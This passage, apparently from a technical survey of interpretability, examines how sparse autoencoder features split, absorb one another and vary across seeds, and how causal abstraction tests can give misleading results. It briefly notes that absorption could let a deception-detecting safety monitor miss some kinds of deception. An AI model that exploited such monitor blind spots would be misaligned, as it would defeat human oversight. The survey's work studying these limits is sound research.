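
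The objective does not refer to the network's own variables. Dhor and Chen point out that it considers only one layer's activations, not the layers that produced them or will use them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a network has one direction for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes, all perpendicular. A dictionary with these six directions reconstructs a blue square from "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine directions, one per combination, reconstructs it from "blue square" alone. Both reconstructions are perfect, but if each property has strength 1, the entries of z add up to 2 with the six directions and to √2, or about 1.41, with the nine. The nine combinations therefore score better on the objective, although the network has separate variables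 for colour and shape.

### Splitting and absorption

A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask and colleagues mention a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three in a larger SAE, for the letters, the digits and encoded plain text. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for those that start with a small "l". Splitting is fairly harmless, since a researcher who finds the narrower features can combine them.

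Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The direction of the "short" feature included a small part of the "starts with S" direction. This part was about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, and this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part.

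The sparsity penalty causes absorption whenever one property implies another. Suppose 25% of activations have the property "starts with S", and 5% also have the property "short". With one feature for each property, the average number of active features is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the "short" feature also carries the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" feature can stay off for "short", and the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Reconstruction is perfect either way. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the solution with absorption. It recovered both properties correctly when they occurred independently.

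Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. These results probably undercount it, because the measure requires the main feature to be completely inactive and one other feature to have a much larger effect than the rest. Absorption could also affect a safety monitor that relies on a feature that seems to represent deception. The feature might not activate on one kind of deception that has its own feature, and the texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

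### Training again with a different seed

SAE training begins from random weights. If it recovered a unique set of features, different starting weights should give the same set, perhaps in a different order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then used an algorithm to pair the features of the two SAEs so that overall similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of its partner, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

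Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, each with a different seed, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had poor descriptions, but some were specific. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10. A researcher who trained only the other SAE would probably have missed it. Failing to find a feature in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

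How much the features of different SAEs overlap depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active entries, and more overlap after longer training. They also found more overlap between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features matched between SAEs of equal size for GPT-2 small, but their SAEs used an L1 penalty, and they compared only decoder directions.

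Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it did so at most 5% of the time. They also compared several designs, all with 16,384 features:

| Design | Active entries | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
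|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with far fewer unstable features, though it needed more active entries. Extending the main TopK SAE's training to 10 billion tokens reduced its share of unstable features only to about 8%.

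A feature that reappears across training runs can still fail to match the concept it seems to represent. Absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, lowers the training loss, so every run could easily produce the same "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on "short".

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Unstable features do not matter much individually. In the main experiment, they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing them still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatically generated descriptions referred to spelling more often for unstable features than for stable ones. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions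 of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively.

These features can still reflect real structure in the activations. Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a plane, and an SAE covers the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart. Training with another seed might produce the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction would then be 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, with a cosine of 0.5, and none would count as having reappeared, although both SAEs had found the same plane. The rotation argument for latent variables is similar, but here the ambiguity affects only part of the dictionary.

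Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the true features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one SAE also approximated those of another well.

This makes it plausible that SAEs trained from different seeds often differ only in how they divide up a shared subspace. But in GPT-2 that subspace is large. The effective dimension of the unstable features was 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable features. Two SAEs could share a subspace of that size without sharing anything as specific as a concept. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises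 this way.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough SAE might contain a unique and complete set of features with no simpler parts, which they call canonical units. To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new feature adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

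Features from the larger dictionary usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added to it if their cosine similarity to every feature already there was below 0.7. When the dictionaries had 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the 1,536 (43%) met this criterion, and adding them all reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them represented the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. SAEs of equal size had a 94% match, so the difference was mostly due to size and not to the random seed.

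A larger dictionary differs from a small one by more than its added features, though. To test whether a large SAE's features had simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on its 49,152 feature directions instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts including science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

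The parts explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so most features are not just sums of a few simpler ones. The breakdown also does not show that GPT-2 itself assembles its representation of Einstein from these parts. The capital E part is to be expected from absorption, in which a feature for a specific word can take over the direction for its first letter. Still, the result makes it hard to regard the features of a large SAE as indivisible. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE size to suit the task. In their tests, the best size for predicting a property from a single feature varied from one dataset to another.

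### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of the correct features in a real network, but researchers can make artificial activations from known directions. They count a direction as recovered if some column of D points almost the same way. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

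When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design with nested dictionaries of increasing size, did about as badly. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

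With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations come close to the same activation, so a fairly good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary is correct. Finding the correct dictionary may be easier in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 80 to 320 active entries in 2,304 dimensions, a much smaller proportion than 20 in 100. But this helps only if equally few of the model's true features are active at once.

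Researchers also have to choose the sparsity without knowing its true value. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) introduced group bias adaptation (GBA), which adjusts each feature until it is active at about a chosen frequency, with different targets for different groups of features. They proved that a simplified version recovers all the features if the data meet certain conditions. In one test, with 4,096 features in 128 dimensions and three active at a time, both GBA and TopK recovered nearly all the features.

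Lamsiyah and colleagues report a later experiment by the same team, which had 128 true features and varied the sparsity. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active entries but only 23.4% with 50. GBA recovered 100% when its target frequencies covered the real ones and 3.9% when they did not. A researcher could not tell from reconstruction error that k was too high, because allowing more active entries generally reduces the error. In GPT-2, increasing k from 32 to 80 raised explained variance from 0.862 to 0.902 while making features less stable. Allowing too many active entries may therefore be one cause of disagreement between seeds.

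### Automatic descriptions

The SAEs described so far have thousands of features each, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have language models describe them. They give one model texts that activate a feature, and it writes a short description, such as "adverbs of frequency". To score the description, a second model uses it to make predictions. In detection scoring, the model predicts which of several new texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature activates on marked tokens in a text. In simulation, an older method, it predicts the activation at every token, and researchers compare these predictions with the real activations.

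A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that the network learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models.

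Scores fell almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. A random network normally responds to a word like "lion" in a similar way each time, so an SAE can easily find a feature for it, and the description of that feature will be correct. Trained networks did differ from random ones in that their later-layer features were active on a wider variety of tokens, while most features in random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

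When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although automatic descriptions could still score highly. A good description is therefore stronger evidence of learned structure when the feature also reappears across seeds.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at their random starting values. In another, they fixed the encoder directions, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value had to stay at 0.8 or above.

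These restricted SAEs came close to ordinary SAEs on standard tests with Gemma-2-2B. They scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 for automatic descriptions, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 for predicting properties from a few features. They did slightly better on targeted edits to the model's knowledge, at 0.73 compared with 0.72. Their explained variance was lower, at 0.79 compared with 0.85.

The comparison is stronger evidence against the benchmarks than evidence that trained SAEs learn nothing. Scores for descriptions and for predicting properties depend on when features are active, which the encoder was free to learn in two of the three versions. The soft-frozen directions are also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to the starting direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions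 typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues tried the soft-frozen version because they had noticed that ordinary SAEs reach most of their accuracy while their decoder directions are still close to their starting points. This could help explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features, since a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point depends heavily on the seed.

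### Descriptions that fit too many features

A description of a trained network's feature can be accurate without being specific. Suppose an SAE has one feature for commas in lists, another for commas in dates and a third for full stops after abbreviations. The description "punctuation" would score reasonably well for all three if the texts without the feature were chosen at random, because most of them would have no punctuation at the relevant place. A harder test would include punctuation that does not activate the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite McCann's (2026) descriptive collision check, which tests whether a description also fits unrelated features.

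Labels that name abstract abilities need further tests. A feature that is active when a model works through a mathematical problem might represent reasoning, or just respond to words like "therefore" and "wait". Ma and colleagues (2026), cited in the same survey, challenged such labels by inserting verbal cues and by rewording texts without changing their meaning. If adding "therefore" to a recipe activates the feature, or rewording a proof switches it off, the feature follows the words more closely than the reasoning. The "reasoning" probes for Qwen3-14B were similarly confounded by benchmark format.

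A feature might pass these tests and still have a misleading description. The examples usually show what activates a feature, but not how it affects the output. Some researchers therefore also describe features by their effects, and the two descriptions may differ. For instance, a feature that is active after the word "not" might make the model more likely to write an apology.

### Probes on features and on raw activations

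If an SAE had found the network's variable for some property, one or a few of its features should be enough to detect that property. Chanin and colleagues tested this on the first letters of tokens, which a probe on the raw activations can detect accurately. For each letter, they took the SAE feature that best matched the probe's direction. None of the public SAEs they tested for Gemma-2-2B did as well as the probe. Sparser SAEs tended to have features that were rarely wrong when active but missed many cases, while less sparse ones had the opposite problem.

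A fairer comparison lets the probe use all the features. The features can't contain more information than the raw activation, but they might make a property easier to learn from few examples, and some experiments have found that SAE probes do better than probes on raw activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain how this result can depend on what the SAE probes are compared with. One study of Gemma compared SAE classifiers with probes on the raw activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) added probes that combined raw activations from all the tokens using learned weights, much of the apparent advantage of SAE probes that pooled features across tokens disappeared.

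The DeepMind team's disappointing results on unfamiliar data support the same conclusion. For a property that researchers can already label, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe on the raw activations. They also find that raw activations worked better for steering in the benchmark on 32 languages, where directions built from SAE features scored 42.3, half the score of differences between average raw activations. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

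These comparisons test how useful SAEs are, but only indirectly test whether their features are real. A raw probe can rely on any correlate of a property, including ones the network doesn't use, so it could outperform a feature that the network does use. The first-letter experiment gives stronger evidence about whether the features are real, because the SAE features missed words that the model could spell.

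### What defenders of SAEs can say

Many of these failures may depend on the SAE's design. JumpReLU is more stable than TopK at the same explained variance, and GBA has a proof of recovery. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE, and its features were much more reproducible. Absorption is harder to fix because it results from rewarding sparsity when some properties imply others. Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing the SAE's size or sparsity is unlikely to be enough, though they hope that designs which represent hierarchies explicitly might help.

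Another reply is that SAEs can be useful for discovery without being unique. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and colleagues (2025) that a reusable vocabulary of features can help researchers find things they had not thought to test for. For example, OpenAI's team found the persona features without having to guess in advance that sarcasm or villainous characters would matter. A discovery that passes an independent test, such as steering, still stands even if an SAE trained with another seed would have missed it. But this argument does not support conclusions about what is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features might let researchers check that a model will never lie, which would require a complete dictionary.

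Another reply is that if separate runs agree on subspaces, perhaps researchers should interpret those rather than individual features. Hu and colleagues cite the GPT-2 results as a case in which a description may hold at a higher level even though its individual components vary. The circle for the days of the week fits this view, since the plane is more informative than seven separate features. But in that case researchers knew which plane to look at and what position in it meant. They would need to divide a 450-dimensional subspace into meaningful parts, which brings back the original problem unless something besides sparsity determines the division.

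### An identifiable quantity without a readable meaning

Dhor and Chen look for uniqueness in the eigenvalues mentioned earlier, which do not depend on the choice of coordinates. They argue that SAE features are unstable because the training objective never asks how features change from one layer to the next, and they propose to study that change directly. Their method treats depth as time, with each layer as a step. It then looks for a set of quantities Ψ, calculated from the activation h, whose values after a step are a linear function of their values before it:

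Ψ(next h) = AΨ(h) + Bu

Here u is the information that attention brings in from other tokens, and A and B are matrices. The approach comes from Koopman operator theory, which represents nonlinear changes in a state as linear changes in functions of that state.

Take a network with two units, x and y, and no attention. Each layer replaces x with 0.5x, and y with 0.8y + x². This is not linear, because of the x². But if we track x² as a third quantity, each layer multiplies it by 0.25, and all three quantities now change linearly:

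| Quantity | Value after one layer |
|---|---|
| x | 0.5x |
| y | 0.8y + x² |
| x² | 0.25x² |

The matrix A has eigenvalues 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Each eigenvalue gives the rate at which some pattern grows or shrinks with depth. For example, the combination y + 1.82x² falls to 80% of its previous value at each layer. We cannot tell from the eigenvalue 0.8 what that combination represents, or whether it represents anything.

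The example works because the three quantities form a closed set, meaning that none of them depends on anything outside the set. With only x and y, no matrix would be exactly right. No finite closed set is known for a real transformer, so Dhor and Chen use the best linear fit for the functions they have chosen. The eigenvalues depend on that choice, but rotating or rescaling the chosen functions doesn't change them. They also added a penalty to SAE training that encourages closure, which reduced the disagreement between spectra estimated from two halves of the data by 41% at the same sparsity.

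Dhor and Chen also prove that the patterns belonging to the eigenvalues cannot generally line up with the directions in which activations vary most. This helps explain why their components predicted the effects of ablations less well than principal components did. The gap shrank to about a quarter of its size as the distance between layers increased.

Several other predictions failed. A version of the estimator for data with extreme values did not behave as the theory predicted. Dhor and Chen expected a difference in how nearly SAE features form a closed set, but it reversed when they selected the features by variance. They also hoped to use spectra to test whether two models share a mechanism, but the test classified two networks with the same architecture but different training seeds as distinct. The networks may have worked differently, or the test may respond to differences unrelated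 to the algorithm. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which algorithm each network implements.

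## Algorithms a network implements

Two networks can give the same answers and work them out differently. Suppose a network sees four shapes, a, b, c and d, and has to judge whether the two pairs are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. The correct answer is the truth value of

(a = b) = (c = d)

Psychologists test abstract reasoning with a task called hierarchical equality, which presents two pairs of objects, (a, b) and (c, d), and asks whether the pairs are both matching or both mismatched. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not managed it. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, V₁ = (a = b) and V₂ = (c = d), and checks whether they are equal. Another computes V₁ and does everything else in a single step, and a third looks up the answer in a table. All three always give the right answer, so researchers have to examine a network's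 internal states to find out which one it uses.

### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. To say which interventions match, a researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network, and chooses a function τ that translates the activations there into values of the variable. The requirement is then

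τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention τ(i)

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use this idea as a common language for patching, ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders.

The following network is a simplified version of one that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) built by hand in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Each input is 0 or 1.

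h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a)
h₃ = max(0, c − d), h₄ = max(0, d − c)
output = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

An output of 0 means "yes" and any other output means "no". If a and b are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. So we can assign V₁ to h₁ and h₂, and count V₁ as true when h₁ and h₂ are equal. We assign V₂ to h₃ and h₄ in the same way.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The network runs on the base input, but one variable takes the value it had on the source input.

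| Run | Input (a, b, c, d) | V₁ | V₂ | Activation (h₁ to h₄) | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1, 1 | False | True | (1, 0, 0, 0) | No |
| Source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | True | False | (0, 0, 1, 0) | No |
| Base with V₁ from the source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | True | True | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Yes |

In the last row, the algorithm predicts "yes" because both variables are now true, and the network also outputs "yes". Neither original run gave that answer, so the patch can't simply have copied it from the source.

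Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions on which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Here it is 100%. If we had assigned V₁ to h₁ alone, some interventions would fail. For example, on the input 0, 1, 1, 1, the activation is (0, 1, 0, 0). Making V₁ true would mean setting h₁ to 0. Since h₁ is already 0, the network would still answer "no", while the algorithm predicts "yes". Over all 64 combinations of a base input and a source pair (a, b), the IIA of this assignment is 42/64, or about 66%.

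### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees and adds up the result:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
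answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network's output is always correct. But suppose we match x₁ to h₁ and patch h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false", although the algorithm predicts "true". If we first rotate the activation back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are x₁ and x₂. We can then replace the first coordinate with its value from the source and rotate forward again. The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

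The function that takes activations to such coordinates is the alignment map. It has to be reversible, so that a patched state can go back into the network. For a linear map R, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the interchange intervention in essentially this form:

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

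I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix with ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to replace and zeros everywhere else.

Nobody knows the right R for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it from examples. For each one, the researcher picks a base, a source and a variable, and runs the algorithm to find out what the answer should be after the intervention. The optimiser then patches the network using the current R and adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to reduce

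−log p(predicted answer | base input, patched activation)

Researchers measure IIA on new pairs of inputs. In the original method, they also had to choose how many coordinates each variable would occupy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns that number, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on hierarchical equality and found a rotation with 100% IIA for V₁ and V₂ together. They also studied a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word. They again reached 100% IIA for a variable that recorded whether one word entailed the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the part of the network they matched to this variable contained separate representations of the two words. Copying both words also copies whatever relation holds between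 them, so the perfect score did not show that the network had computed the relation at that point. The equality network did not have this problem, because its representation of a = b could not be split into separate representations of a and b.

A high IIA therefore needs interpretation. It also rests on the assumption that the network still corresponds to the algorithm during the intervention. Lin and Liu say researchers should state this assumption.

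### Thousands of explanations for one small network

With a small enough network, researchers can check every possible explanation instead of searching for one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They counted 56 ways to build XOR using only "and", "or" and "not" gates in up to three levels, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

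One study first looked for circuits by running every part of a network that connects the inputs to the output as if it were a network of its own, and 85 of these parts computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, which can often be done in more than one way. If a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are, a boundary between 0 and 1 makes it an "or" gate, while a boundary between 1 and 2 makes it an "and" gate. A reading counted only if each gate followed consistently from the ones before it. Even so, the circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

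A search in the other direction started with two candidate algorithms and looked for their variables in the network. It found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore did not establish which algorithm the network implemented or where in the network it was implemented.

The number of circuits partly reflects a lenient test, which each copy of X also passed on its own in the earlier example. The 159 mappings are more troubling because they passed a stricter test, interchange interventions.

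As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates a network was trained to compute at once rose from one to four, and then showed no significant change up to six.

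Language models are much wider than these networks and do far more tasks, so the two trends would have opposite effects and we can't extrapolate from them. XOR on two inputs has only four cases, so an experimenter has very few ways to tell algorithms apart. On the other hand, the search skipped the densest circuits, so the true counts are higher. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has either none or at least that many. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

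### A theorem about unlimited alignment maps

Distributed alignment search originally used rotations. There is no such limit in the definition of causal abstraction, and some networks may encode variables in ways that a rotation can't separate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, the test becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

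1. Someone could number all the possible inputs, as with finite texts.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has activations that produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice.

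The intervention on hierarchical equality illustrates the proof. By the second condition, the activation identifies the input, so a sufficiently complex map can turn the base activation into two coordinates: "V₁ is false" and "the input was 1, 0, 1, 1". Patching V₁ from the source changes the first coordinate to "V₁ is true" and leaves the second unchanged. No real input gives that combination, since 1 and 0 are not equal. The map can therefore send it back to any unused activation, including one for which the network answers "yes", which exists by the third condition. If nothing has been patched, the map returns the original activation, and the network gives the right answer by the fifth condition.

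The match here comes from the map. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer, so the same construction would work for an algorithm that the network does not resemble.

### Perfect scores on random networks

Proving that such a map exists does not show that it can be found in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the nonlinear ones. They first tested a three-layer network on hierarchical equality. With a nonlinear map, IIA for V₁ and V₂ was almost perfect in every layer. With linear maps, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, which on its own might suggest that the variables are no longer present in that layer. The most complex map reached more than 80% IIA even when the network had random weights.

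But a third algorithm, which copies the first shape and computes the answer from that copy, stayed at about 50% with every type of map. The theorem guarantees a perfect map for such an algorithm if the conditions hold, but the reversible networks used were apparently not powerful enough to express it.

The next experiment tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on the task about Anna and Tom, in which the model must name the person who receives something. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it answers B for the first order and A for the second. With a nonlinear map, IIA was perfect at every model size before any training, when the models could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because they fail its fifth condition.

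In the largest model, the ability to do the task began to emerge around training step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers reached nearly perfect alignment throughout training, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This is some reason to trust linear maps more. However, their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps, too, may have learned part of the task.

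This repeats the dispute over probe complexity, because a powerful alignment map can learn an algorithm itself, just as a powerful probe can learn a property. The map determines which state goes back into the network, so it can learn which states produce the desired answers, even though interventions were supposed to avoid this problem by testing what the network does with a state. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Controls from probing are still useful here, as Arora and colleagues showed in an earlier study that applied control tasks to causal abstraction. A comparison with a map trained on a random network would have shown that the eight-layer map's perfect score meant very little.

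### Rocks, walls and computers

Philosophers had a similar argument long before anyone looked for algorithms in language models. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states. If we label the rock's first and third states A and the other two B, the rock goes through the same sequence as the program. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1988, and John Searle suggested in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If any object implements any program, we learn nothing about the brain by calling it a computer.

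David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if it passes through the right sequence of states and would also have followed the program had it been in a different state. If the program's state has several parts, the object must also have a separate part for each. The rock fails both tests because the labels cover only what actually happened.

Interchange interventions test counterfactuals and treat each variable separately, which seems to be what Chalmers asked for. But according to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is an even stronger version of the old argument, because the alignment map can supply both the separate parts and the right responses.

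Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless accept a permissive definition: a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some map from a suitable class. They are willing to let that class include every reversible map. Such a map gives control, since it specifies how to change the network to get each effect the algorithm predicts, but it may not give a good explanation.

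Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit with two internal units. The first computes V₁, whether a = b. The second computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No unit computes V₂, whether c = d. But V₁ and the final answer together determine V₂, since the answer is "yes" exactly when V₁ and V₂ agree. A map that calculates V₂ this way matches the circuit to the standard algorithm with perfect IIA. Many people would still deny that the circuit compares c with d and then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is really about what makes a good explanation.

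### Restricting the map

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which would rule out the alignment for the two-unit circuit. Changing V₁ from true to false while keeping V₂ fixed has to reverse the final answer, from 1 to 0 in some cases and from 0 to 1 in others. If the difference between source and base is the same in both cases, a linear patch adds the same amount to the second unit, so it can't produce both changes.

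Part of the case for linear maps, as for linear probes, is that later layers can easily read a linear variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard also wrote that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But Csordás and colleagues found such variables in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. These networks could store each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector along that direction. A search limited to linear maps could miss a variable stored this way.

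Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a false rule of English in which a man "is" and a woman "are". Suppose an activation has two coordinates, g for the subject's gender and n for its number. Later layers choose the verb from n alone: "is" if it is negative and "are" if it is positive. Now define new coordinates

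z₁ = g, z₂ = n − g

and patch z₁ from a sentence about a woman into one about a man.

| Run | g | n | z₁ | z₂ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| First sentence with z₁ from the second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

Keeping z₂ at 0 while raising z₁ to 1 forces n up to 1. Gender therefore appears to control the verb, but only because the map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated one that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can create one whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction, relative to the spread within each group and the distance to the point where the output changes. Under stricter conditions, rotations can too. In Pythia-1B, they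 trained a map that made the false rule appear to hold. It was a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates, so it had little more freedom than a rotation alone.

The model's normal output already contradicts the rule in this case, so nobody would be misled. The other example is more serious. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If so, patching the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not find such a variable, but the slightly less constrained map did, and interventions on held-out sums worked well.

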